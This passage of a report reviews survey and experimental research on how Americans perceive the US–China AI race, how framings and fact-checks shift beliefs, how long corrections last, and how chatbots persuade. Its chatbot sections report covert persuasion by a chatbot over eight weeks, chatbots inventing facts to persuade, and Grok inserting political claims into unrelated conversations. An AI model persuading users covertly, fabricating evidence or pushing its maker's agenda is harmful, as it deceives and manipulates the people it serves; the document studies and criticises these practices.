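| How important is federal regulation? | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand the problems before releasing more AI? | No significant change | +0.31 |

The article on risks had larger effects on every question. It also reduced trust in science by 0.22 points, which someone arguing for AI safety research might not want.

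These figures may overstate the effect of a real article. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but they couldn't do the same for the comparison group, which had no article to read. The groups may therefore have differed in patience as well as in what they had read. Each reader also saw only one side, whereas newspaper readers may see a reply the next day. Because each article combined several arguments, nobody can tell which one mattered.

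### What happens when the objections are included

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Grace, 2024) reports an informal survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. About 570 people took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered", read one argument, and estimated it again.

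In the first round, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split that uneven would occur about once in 80 tries. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

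Grace thinks the counterarguments explain the difference, which is plausible. But they varied between rounds of the survey, not between randomly chosen groups in one round, and the first round had only 40 people. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy".

The same survey shows that people's opinion of an argument may reveal little about its effect. As a control, Grace and her colleague Nathan Young included an "argument" that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, which gave no reason to expect a disaster. Respondents found it the third most compelling of the eleven, but it was the third worst at raising estimates. This is another reason not to assume that the most compelling message in the study by Trippenbach and colleagues would change the most minds.

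The arguments that most raised estimates were about familiar human problems getting out of control. One of them, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls "catastrophic tools", is that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and make them available to more people. But only about 45 people read each argument, so the exact ranking means little.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, probably because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, it gave the experts' estimate as about 5%. Before reading anything, people had put the risk at 24% on average, with a median of 11%, so many of them would have learned that experts were less worried than they were.

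The same thing could happen with figures about the race. Learning that a Chinese model is eight months behind may reassure someone who thinks China is ahead but alarm someone who thought China was years behind. A writer who doesn't know what the audience believes can't predict which reaction the figure will produce.

### Definitions and bias

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is the newest guide to communicating about AI, but most of its evidence is several years old. FrameWorks, an American think tank that studies how to explain social issues, surveyed 7,867 people in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023, starting before ChatGPT came out. It also held focus groups in 2023 and did its last interviews in August 2024.

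The three waves tested 32 messages. Some defined AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Others explained how biased data leads to biased results, or appealed to justice, fairness or rights. None mentioned China, a race or the effect of safety rules on competitiveness.

The effects that FrameWorks presents as support for its recommendations are mostly between 2% and 7%. For example, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher among people who read a message saying that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people than among people who read nothing. It was only 1.75% higher among people who read a version about bias that didn't mention power. Some of the effects may be due to chance, because 32 messages and five sets of questions allow 160 comparisons, and about eight of those would be statistically significant even if no message worked.

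The finding most relevant to writing about the race is that a definition can change what people worry about. In interviews and focus groups, people who heard that AI isn't conscious became less afraid that it would take over and more inclined to talk about how humans use it. That is an improvement only if the definition gave them a good reason to be less afraid.

### Framings offered in place of a race

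Writers who dislike the word "race" have proposed several alternatives, including the framing of a danger that both countries share. Like Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) warned that believing in a race could make countries careless about safety. It considered this a greater danger to each country than falling behind. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* similarly argues that a race can leave both countries worse off even if one gains power over the other.

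Zhang and Dafoe's war-risk article is the closest thing to a test of this framing, but people may react differently to a warning about an accident or uncontrollable AI than to one about war. The same survey suggests that a message about US–China cooperation would be most believable if it focused on making AI systems' values match human ones. Americans put the chance of cooperation on that at 48% on average, compared with 40% for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties.

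Another alternative is a contest over who makes the best use of AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says that China treats AI as a means, not an end, and that President Xi Jinping speaks of winning "advantages" in AI, not of winning or losing a war. This framing might suit the many Americans who, RAND inferred, want their country to lead because they see AI as an opportunity. But it can be just as hostile. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* also emphasises adoption, but describes a contest that the fastest military wins.

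A newer framing is paced development, the idea that AI should advance no faster than people can make it safe. Amodei and the employees who signed the statement on pacing in July 2026 use this language. The closest poll question is *Politico*'s about pausing AI, but "pause" suggests stopping, and people may feel differently about a slower pace.

| Framing | Example | Evidence so far | What it can hide |
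|---|---|---|---|
| National race | "We must get there before China does." | A China prompt lowered support for limits in one poll; the nationalist article of 2019 had little effect | China's own rules, and the difference between a company's delay and a country's |
| Shared danger | "An AI disaster would hurt both countries." | One article about war lowered support for military AI; a similar one did not. Warnings about accidents or loss of control are untested in this context | The chance that the other country won't hold back |
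| Contest over adoption | "The country that uses AI best will gain most." | Untested | The military and security value of having the best models |
| Paced development | "AI should advance no faster than we can make it safe." | Untested | How long the delays would be and who would have to accept them |
| Everyday harms | "AI could cost you your job." | Messages about jobs and children were the most compelling in one study; their effect on the race claim is untested | How common the harm is |

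To compare these framings properly, researchers would need a group that reads nothing about a race, which Zhang and Dafoe's experiment lacked. They would also need to ask about the race claim and the trade-off claim separately, because a message could make people more willing to cooperate with China without changing their belief that safety rules make a country less competitive.

Until someone runs that experiment, a writer has little reason to think one of these framings will persuade more people than another, so accuracy is a better basis for choosing.

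### When a framing misleads

Every framing leaves something out. An omission is a fault only when readers come away with a false belief that the missing fact would have prevented. A writer can check by imagining that a reader learns the fact later. If it would change what the reader thought the writer was telling them, it belongs in the text.

The first half of the sentence "China is months behind us, and every safety rule brings it closer" is roughly right for the best models. The second half ignores rules that take little time and precautions that prevent longer delays, so readers will think the evidence supports a claim that it contradicts.

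The sentence "China already regulates AI, so we can slow down without losing anything" is just as misleading in the other direction. China does have binding rules, but they exempt systems that companies don't offer to the public, and the United States would probably lose the lead if it alone paused for a long time.

Messages about cooperation can mislead too. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting where researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars compared the two countries' rules for advanced AI. But it says government cooperation on AI policy has not survived the political freeze. A writer who mentions only the meeting might lead readers to think the two governments are already working together.

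Some advice from researchers and campaigners raises the same problem. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of real harm, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". They acknowledge that such stories lead people to think these deaths are more common than they may be. The stories are true, and a campaigner can fairly tell them to show that a harm is possible. But a campaigner who relies on readers overestimating the danger is misleading them. Campaigners can avoid this by giving the number of known cases or saying that nobody knows how many there are.

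The FrameWorks Institute has the opposite aim. It wants "existential fears pushed to the background" so that people will concentrate on bias and injustice, and it considers it a mistake to see AI as an intelligent being that threatens humanity. It recommends a definition in which AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", which reassured some people who had feared a takeover. But people who warn about losing control of AI mostly worry about what a system can do and which goals it pursues, and a system could be dangerous without being conscious. Experts disagree about how large that danger is. The definition may correct the belief that AI is conscious like humans but give people the false impression that experts have settled the question of danger.

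Even the messages Zhang and Dafoe suggested for future research need careful wording. They proposed testing opinion pieces or videos explaining that American investment in military AI will make cooperation with China less likely. That is a reasonable forecast, but someone could argue that China will negotiate only with a strong rival. A fair message would say that investment "may" make cooperation less likely and explain why.

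### One rule, framed fairly in two ways

A writer can choose an emphasis without misleading anyone. The two passages below describe the same proposal, a law requiring American companies to test powerful AI models before release.

> **Emphasis on rivalry.** American companies make the most capable AI models, and their Chinese competitors are some months behind. A testing law that delayed every American release could shrink that lead. The size of the effect would depend on how long the tests took and what Chinese rules require. Tests that found security flaws could also help protect the lead.

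> **Emphasis on shared danger.** American and Chinese companies are both building AI systems they can't always control, and a serious accident could harm people in both countries. An American testing law could catch some dangers before release, but it would bind only American companies, so Chinese ones might catch up during testing.

Each passage includes the main fact that someone on the other side would raise, and neither presents a forecast as certain.

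Without the last two sentences of the first passage and the last sentence of the second, both would be the kind of message that researchers usually test. Grace's first round suggests that the shorter versions might persuade more people, though nobody has checked this for messages about the race. Someone trying to correct misconceptions should keep those sentences, even though a campaigner may be tempted to cut them. Without them, the first passage suggests that testing can only make the country lose its lead, and the second that testing has no downside.

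## Delivering a correction and making it last

A reader who learns today that American companies make the most capable AI models may be halfway back to the old belief by next week. Researchers who corrected other political misconceptions usually found that the effect shrank within days, though they disagree about how much remained after two weeks. They studied beliefs about elections and politicians, not AI, so their results are only a guide to how long a correction about the AI race would last.

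### What remains after two weeks

Researchers measure how long a correction's effect lasts with a panel experiment, in which they question the same people more than once. They show the correction to a random part of the sample, then compare that group's answers with everyone else's on the same day and again later.

In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), Chae, Groeling and Song report two panel experiments with 6,983 Americans. The first used claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley that the organisation PolitiFact had fact-checked. People updated their beliefs immediately, but the effect had largely faded two weeks later.

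Porter and Wood reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021), which tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

The same two researchers belonged to a team that ran eight panel experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023). *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that 48.9% of the effect of a fact-check remained after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks, though the later estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These figures replace the 66% and 50% originally reported. The only statistical support for a lasting effect had come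 from a copying error in the code, which used the one-week answers in place of the later ones. Of the six false claims that the team followed for more than two weeks, the correction still had a clear effect on only one.

Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues tested a much stronger treatment in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. Just before the 2024 election, they gave 871 conservative Republicans a long online course. A randomly chosen group got about 24 lessons on voting and fraud claims, while the rest learned about the three branches of government. Everyone could take notes, ask an AI tutor questions and earn small bonuses for correct answers. The election lessons raised confidence in American elections generally by 9.6 points on a 100-point scale, and confidence in the 2020 election by 10.9 points. Two weeks later, the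 gains were 3.6 and 3.4 points.

| Study | Correction | Delay | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | Fact-checks of claims about US politicians | Two weeks | Little |
| Porter and Wood | 22 fact-checks in four countries | More than two weeks | Most effects still detectable |
| Coppock and colleagues, after the errata | Fact-checks during the 2020 US election | One week | 49% of the effect |
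| Coppock and colleagues, after the errata | The same, for six claims | More than two weeks | 34%, possibly zero |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | About 24 lessons on elections | Two weeks | 38% and 32% of the effects |

These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose a fact-check lowers belief by 0.6 points on a five-point scale and a third of that remains after two weeks. A large experiment could detect the remaining 0.2 points, so one team could truthfully call the effect durable because it was still detectable, while another could say it had largely faded because two-thirds of it was gone.

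The course on elections also lost most of its effect, but the initial effect was large. Stagnaro and colleagues cautiously counted everyone who missed the follow-up as having returned to their original view. But they had excluded people who didn't want to take part in a long study, and they paid the rest an average of $8.85. A course like this is impractical for the general public, but it might suit legislative or newsroom staff, who influence what many people hear about AI.

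Correcting a single error may also leave the wider belief unchanged. Stagnaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Carey and others, who debunked particular claims about a 2022 election in Arizona without changing voters' general beliefs about fraud. Someone could learn that China has binding AI rules and still believe that American rules will let China take the lead. That belief is a forecast, so its persistence doesn't mean the correction failed.

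### A reminder in the first week

Chae and colleagues' second experiment tested a simple way to make corrections last. It used two misleading claims from the 2024 campaign, one about Kamala Harris defunding the police and one about Donald Trump cutting Medicare. The researchers varied the delay before the follow-up questions to see when the effect faded. They also sent some people reminders to consider whether the claims were accurate, without repeating the whole fact-check.

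Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* reports that the effect of a fact-check weakened after about five to seven days, but people who received reminders were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks. *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own group, attributes the weakening to the correction no longer coming to mind when people need it, though they haven't necessarily forgotten it.

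If that is right, a reminder can be very short, because the reader already has the information. A newsletter that ran the correction about American AI models could add this a few days later:

> Last week we looked at which country makes the most capable AI models. If someone told you today that China does, how accurate would that be? We last checked the ranking on [date].

This reminder wouldn't help a subscriber who had skipped the original article, so it should include a link to the article. It also wouldn't reach everyone, because an editor can't pay people to open a message the way researchers can.

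The timing of the first correction may also matter. MindBlog's *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021) reproduces the abstract of a study by Brashier and colleagues. In two experiments, 2,683 people read true and false headlines from social media, with "true" and "false" tags shown before, during or after each headline. A week later, people who had seen the tags after the headlines were best at telling the true headlines from the false. The effect of a reply beneath a misleading headline about Chinese AI may therefore last longer than that of a warning above it. But a tag is much simpler than a correction with a replacement explanation, and the order could matter less once readers have an explanation to remember.

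Frequent reminders may mislead people about what others believe. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (Wack, Allan and colleagues, 2026) describes this concern about repeated fact-checks. A reader who keeps seeing "No, China does not have the best AI models" might conclude that nearly everyone thinks it does, when a third of Americans have no opinion. The sample reminder therefore avoids the phrase "many people think".

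Corrections about AI also need a check that most fact-checks don't, because the facts may change while readers still remember the old ones. If an editor schedules three weekly reminders about the December ranking, a new Chinese model could make the third one false. Someone has to check the ranking again before each reminder goes out, and send a new correction if it has changed. Facts such as China's 2017 plan and its 2023 rules on chatbots are much safer to put in an automatic reminder.

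### When leaders keep repeating the claim

Nyhan, whose early work started the worry that corrections backfire, now thinks false political beliefs survive mainly because corrections fade and often don't reach the people who hold those beliefs, and because politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the false claims.

Nyhan's clearest example is the false claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States. Belief that he was born in the country rose immediately after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. Belief in the false claim seems to have declined again after Donald Trump, who had promoted it, disavowed it in the autumn of 2016. Both changes fit the argument, but the polls can't show how much of the relapse came from fading memory and how much from politicians repeating the claim.

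The evidence on how many people see corrections is more direct. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check, so even an excellent correction would have changed few minds among the other 97%.

Officials and companies constantly repeat the claim that America must beat China in the AI race. A reader who learns that China regulates AI will probably hear that claim several times before seeing the first reminder of the correction.

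Hearing "America must beat China" again doesn't by itself revive a factual error. The slogan expresses a goal and a fear, and someone can accept it while knowing that American models lead and that China has AI rules. Repeating it undermines a correction when the speaker adds a false claim, such as that Chinese companies face no restrictions, or when listeners infer one.

Most Republicans haven't adopted President Trump's view that the United States leads in AI, so people don't simply absorb whatever leaders repeat. In Porter and Wood's experiments, reading a false claim raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale. If repetition by leaders does sustain errors about AI, it probably takes many exposures, and no one seems to have measured the effect.

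Nyhan recommends paying more attention to the people who pass claims on. In one field experiment he cites, researchers reminded state legislators that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were then less likely to make claims that fact-checkers or others publicly questioned. Nyhan also reports that statistics on a politician's repeated false statements damage the politician's standing more than a fact-check of one false claim does.

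A writer could send a short note to a senator's staff before a hearing, with the text of China's 2023 measures and a sentence the senator could safely say: "China has AI rules, but they focus on different dangers from ours." The writer should likewise send the 2017 plan to a campaign group that tells its supporters China never set out to lead in AI. A fact-checker who keeps a record of repeated errors should count only factual ones. If a senator repeatedly says that losing the race would be a disaster, the fact-checker should leave that out because it is a judgement.

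Nyhan also advises journalists to leave party labels out of factual disputes where they can, and to rely on nonpartisan experts. He gives genetically modified food as an example of an issue still open to this approach, since Americans had many doubts about it when he wrote but did not divide consistently by party. Views on AI competition with China already differ somewhat by party, so the headline "China does regulate AI" is better than "Republicans wrong about Chinese AI rules". The second would give Republicans a reason to defend the error, and it would be unfair because Democrats make it too.

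### Who should deliver it

People may find a message more believable when it comes from someone they trust, or from someone they would expect to say the opposite. Nyhan mentions local weather forecasters and an evangelical climate scientist as messengers on climate change, and internal tobacco company documents as evidence on smoking. He also cites an experiment in which readers found a former anti-GM campaigner's argument for the benefits of genetically modified crops stronger when they learned of the campaigner's earlier views.

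The effect isn't reliable, though. In *Processing political misinformation*, a study of claims by Donald Trump, the source of the correction mattered less than the researchers had expected, and less than whether people supported Trump. The study discusses earlier work by the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who found that an unlikely source helped when Republicans debunked rumours about health care reform. The researchers suggest that an unlikely source works best when the correction clearly goes against the messenger's own party, which was less true of the claims they tested.

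A politically committed messenger can still correct a misconception. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) concludes that people can learn from fact-checkers who openly take a side.

An unexpected source on AI would be a retired general who favours racing and points out that China has binding AI rules, or a campaigner for slowing down who points out that China has planned since 2017 to lead the world in AI. Neither would have to change sides, because both facts are compatible with either position. If no such messenger is available, a clear correction from an ordinary journalist is probably almost as good.

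A chatbot's nationality could matter more in this debate than in most. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) describes an experiment in China on correcting climate misinformation with a geopolitical angle. A foreign or a Chinese AI delivered the correction, with or without evidence, and there was a separate comparison group. The experiment tested whether people see a foreign chatbot as hostile, much as partisans tend to see neutral news coverage as biased against them.

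This design would suit the race claim well. A Chinese reader could reject ChatGPT's statement that American models lead because ChatGPT is American, or because it gave no evidence. Varying the chatbot's nationality and the evidence separately would show which objection mattered. American readers might find the same statement more convincing from an unexpected source, a Chinese chatbot such as DeepSeek, than from an American company's product.

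### Open and hidden persuasion by chatbots

When correcting a misconception, a chatbot can answer each reader's own objections, which an article can't do. Someone who thinks China is ahead because of a headline about Kimi K3 needs a different explanation than someone who thinks so after reading about Chinese robots.

Short conversations with AI can change political opinions. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes American trials in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. A 2025 study in *Science* by Kobi Hackenburg and others found that long conversations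 full of information were the most persuasive.

Researchers in such experiments usually pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared this with more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

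| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Change on a scale combining three questions | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Typical amount of text about basic income | 54 words in each conversation that mentioned it | 212 words |

The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, though a very small effect did show up on the finer scale. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But lack of opportunity wasn't the only problem, because people whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more arguments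 and were no more persuaded.

Hiding the argument didn't fully work either. Users in that group were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. People in the open conversation were far more aware of the attempt, and it still changed their minds. A chatbot that corrects errors about AI can therefore state its purpose, since hiding it is dishonest and seems to gain nothing.

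The 21-point figure warrants some caution because Velez and colleagues measured it immediately after the conversation. People had encountered the hidden arguments at various times over eight weeks, so some of the arguments' effect may already have faded. A separate test in the same project gives a better idea of how long a conversation's effect lasts. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced account. The praise shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101, or about 60%, remained three weeks later. That effect lasted better than those of most of the fact-checks, but it was a change of opinion, not the correction of a factual belief.

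The chatbot in the main experiment argued against whatever each person already thought, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. The same technique could persuade people that China has the best AI models or that it doesn't, so its success is not evidence that the chatbot's claims are true.

Reaching people also remains a problem. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that only about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues in a week of September 2026. Suppose an open conversation about Chinese AI corrected 21 of every 100 misinformed people who had one, but only 3 in 100 misinformed people ever started one, about the share that read the fact-checks in 2016. The number of misinformed people would fall by less than 1%.

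### When users hear that the chatbot is biased

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied what happens when people distrust a chatbot. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer job for Americans. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view.

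Before the conversation, a quarter of the sample read nothing about bias. Another quarter read a general statement that AI systems can be biased. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and half of that group also saw true information linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party. Republicans, for instance, learned of his donation to Biden's campaign, and Democrats learned of his donation to Trump's inaugural fund.

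| Warning | Average fall in agreement, on a scale from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus information on Altman | 0.86 |

The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%, while the general warning made no clear difference. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than tuning out.

The strongest warning may have removed more than 28% of the conversation's effect. Everyone in the experiment started out agreeing at least moderately with the false belief, so some people would probably have given a lower rating the second time anyway, through regression to the mean. The experiment couldn't measure this because it had no comparison group that skipped the conversation. If regression to the mean accounted for 0.3 of the 1.2-point drop, the conversation lowered ratings by only 0.9 points, and the strongest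 warning removed 38% of that.

One of the six "misconceptions", that the government should balance its budget as a household does, was partly a value judgement. A chatbot that corrects beliefs about the AI race could easily make the same mistake by treating opposition to a safety rule as a factual error.

Knowing that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to cause the same resistance. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which policy messages were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from AI. People may see AI as neutral until somebody connects it with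 a party, and companies' political donations are making that connection easier.

### Invented facts and interested companies

A persuasive chatbot may invent evidence. PsyPost reports that the chatbots in the 2025 studies used fabricated facts as well as real ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison, who cite Hackenburg's study as an example of persuasion through deception, told ChatGPT not to make anything up. It still changed many minds, so a chatbot doesn't seem to need false claims to persuade.

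Telling a chatbot to be truthful is still a weak safeguard on this subject. A model that finished training in spring 2026 would have no information about Kimi K3 or the December ranking unless it searched for them, and might confidently describe a gap that no longer exists. Anyone using a chatbot to correct beliefs about AI should give it a short list of dated sources, require it to cite one for each fact, and have a person check a sample of its answers.

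The companies that make the leading chatbots have a direct interest in what people believe about AI policy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited competition with China in support of policies they wanted. When a chatbot from either company corrects someone's belief about how much safety rules reduce competitiveness, the correction concerns its maker's own business. Any bias could favour racing or slowing down, depending on the company.

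None of the experiments shows a company steering its chatbot's answers on AI policy, but doing so would not be technically difficult. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic partly because an AI company might want to promote it. They suggest that independent auditors repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political.

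A writer can do a small version of this by asking several companies' models, including a Chinese one, whether safety rules reduce competitiveness, and comparing the answers. A model is unsuitable for the job if its answer presents the forecast as a fact. Agreement among the models proves little, because developers train them on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's answers, so only the original documents and test results can settle the facts.

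The chatbot should also tell people about the conflict of interest before the conversation starts:

> This chatbot uses a model made by [company], which would gain or lose money from AI regulation. It can check facts about AI in the United States and China and will give a dated source for each. It won't tell you which policy to support.

Researchers haven't tested a notice like this. The general warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment didn't measurably reduce persuasion, but a statement about money is more specific and might. It still belongs there, because a reader who would trust the chatbot less after learning who made it has good reason to want to know.

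## Judging whether a correction worked

Germans guess on average that Chinese companies own a third of the foreign direct investment in their country (businesses, or large stakes in them, owned by foreign companies). The true share is about 1%. In *When Facts Fail*, Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues (2026) showed people the real figure. Those people became more positive about how Chinese investment affects jobs and innovation, but no more willing to accept it. This is probably the closest comparison for a correction about the AI race, because it also deals with an exaggerated belief about China's economic strength.

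### Chinese investment in Germany

Kaeppel and colleagues asked 2,365 adults in a 2023 national panel survey to estimate how Germany's foreign investment was divided among four origins. The average answers, with approximate official figures in parentheses, were 33% for China (1%), 25% for the United States (19%), 29% for other EU countries (50%) and 13% for the rest of the world (30%).

The researchers then assigned households at random to four groups of about 600 people. One group saw the official figures beside their own guesses, with a chart that put China in 13th place. Two groups read the views of unnamed "politicians and experts", either for or against Chinese investment. The fourth read nothing. The table shows how the official figures changed people's answers on four measures.

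| Measure | What people did | Answers without any text | Effect of the official figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Rated what Chinese investment does for German jobs and innovation, from −5 to 5 | About a quarter called it harmful | +0.23 standard deviations for jobs, +0.21 for innovation |
| Investment agreement | Rated their support for a deal between Germany and China, from −5 to 5 | Average of −0.8 | +0.05 standard deviations, not significant |
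| Choice of investor | Chose between two proposals with randomly varied features | Chinese investors about 40 percentage points less likely to win than identical EU ones | No significant change |
| Rescue of a bankrupt firm | Said how many of 500 jobs a Chinese buyer must save to match an EU or US buyer who saves 250 | About 350 | No significant change |

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations was about half a point on the 11-point scale. The 40-percentage-point gap between EU and Chinese investors comes from a conjoint experiment that varied the investor's country, whether the investor was state-owned, the industry and the size of the stake. Proposals from American investors were about 20 percentage points less likely to be chosen than those from EU investors. If the three origins appeared equally often, people picked roughly 70% of the EU proposals, 50% of the American ones and 30% of the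 Chinese ones.

Describing the result for the investment agreement as "no change" overstates its certainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.17 standard deviations, so the official figures may have raised support a little.

### Why preferences stayed put

The guess of 33% may not have been a firm belief. Someone who had no idea and split the total evenly between the four origins would have given China 25%. In the group that read nothing, the size of a person's error was unrelated to their support for the investment agreement (a correlation of −0.02). Correcting a belief is unlikely to change a preference that never depended on it.

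Many Germans object to Chinese investment for political reasons; 64% thought it bad for Germany's political autonomy, compared with 44% who thought it bad for the economy. People who learn that China owns 1% of the total can't tell from that figure whether a Chinese owner would use a German company for political ends.

*When Facts Fail* is an accurate title if it means that the correction failed to change preferences, but the paper doesn't show that people rejected the fact. Its main outcomes didn't include a second estimate of China's share, so they don't show how many people accepted the 1% figure.

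The change in perceived benefits is also hard to interpret, because people who saw the official figures rated American investment more highly too. Those ratings rose by 0.28 standard deviations for jobs and 0.33 for innovation, more than the ratings of Chinese investment did. Ratings of American investment also rose among people who read warnings about China or praise of Chinese investment. Kaeppel and colleagues suggest that the warnings made American investment seem like a good substitute, while better news about China made people view foreign investment in general more favorably. But the comparison group had read nothing, so part of the rise may come from reading any text about investment. That can't be the whole explanation, because the warnings had no clear effect on ratings of EU investment.

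### Corrections that did change attitudes

In a more encouraging Canadian experiment, Li, Kuang and Zhang (2019, *Misperceptions of Chinese Investments in Canada and Their Correction*) found that correcting people's errors substantially reduced their bias against Chinese investment projects. Canadians had guessed that 30% of the foreign investment in their country was Chinese, when the official figure was 3%.

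But Li and colleagues corrected two errors. Canadians also knew little about the rules for foreign investors, and only 7% answered all three questions about them correctly. In the UBC Political Science interview *Xiaojun Li on Misperceptions of Chinese investments, and China-North Korea trade*, Li explained that correcting either error alone did not meaningfully change attitudes, and only people who learned both the true amount of investment and the true rules became much more favourable.

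The German and Canadian results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Kaeppel and colleagues corrected only the amount, which wasn't enough in Canada either. A person worried about Chinese AI may also wrongly believe both that China has the best models and that Chinese companies face no rules. Correcting one belief might not ease the worry, because the other still supports it. No one seems to have tested this for AI, and Li left open whether the Canadian effect would last.

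In May 2024, another research team gave 3,001 Americans a true-or-false quiz about affordable housing. Some learned the right answers about who lives in such housing and who pays for it. Others learned the right answers about its supposed harms, such as more crime and lower property values. A control group took the quiz without learning any answers.

| | Control group | Correction about residents and funding | Correction about harms |
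|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers about residents and funding, when asked again | 78% | 95% | Slightly above the control group |
| Right answers about harms, when asked again | 76% | Slightly above the control group | 89% |
| Support affordable housing | 61% | 64% | 67% |
| Expect crime, traffic and similar local conditions to stay the same or improve | 34% | 38% | 44% |

Both corrections raised support for housing, one by 0.09 standard deviations and the other by 0.12. The researchers had expected the smallest effects on support for housing near people's own homes. Instead, the correction about harms had no clear effect on support for housing across the state and a larger effect on support for housing a two-minute walk away. The researchers measured everything in one sitting, and the participants were already fairly well informed, which left little room for improvement.

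The housing correction addressed a reason people had for objecting. Someone who opposes a building because they expect it to bring crime has less reason to oppose it after learning that it won't. Research on immigration gives this explanation some support. In *Intervening in Anti-Immigrant Sentiments*, a study of 2,049 Americans, Abascal, Huang and Tran found that facts about immigrants' effects on crime, jobs and taxes raised support for more immigration. They did not report the same effect for facts about how well immigrants learn English.

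*Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* reports that, with one exception, most earlier experiments with corrective information about immigration had only muted effects on attitudes. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023), a guide for economists, describes a similar pattern in other fields, where information usually changes beliefs much more than it changes attitudes or behaviour. In one American experiment it cites, information on incomes made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had risen, but hardly affected the policies they wanted.

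### Learning that your country is ahead

Learning that American companies make the most capable AI models could make some readers more willing to take time for safety tests and others more eager to protect the lead, and these reactions could cancel out. Suppose 15 of every 100 readers newly support a testing law after the correction and 15 others newly oppose it. Total support would be unchanged, although 30 people had changed their minds. A researcher can look for this by asking separately how worried people are about falling behind and how much they want to keep the lead, and by asking them for a one-sentence explanation of their answer about the law.

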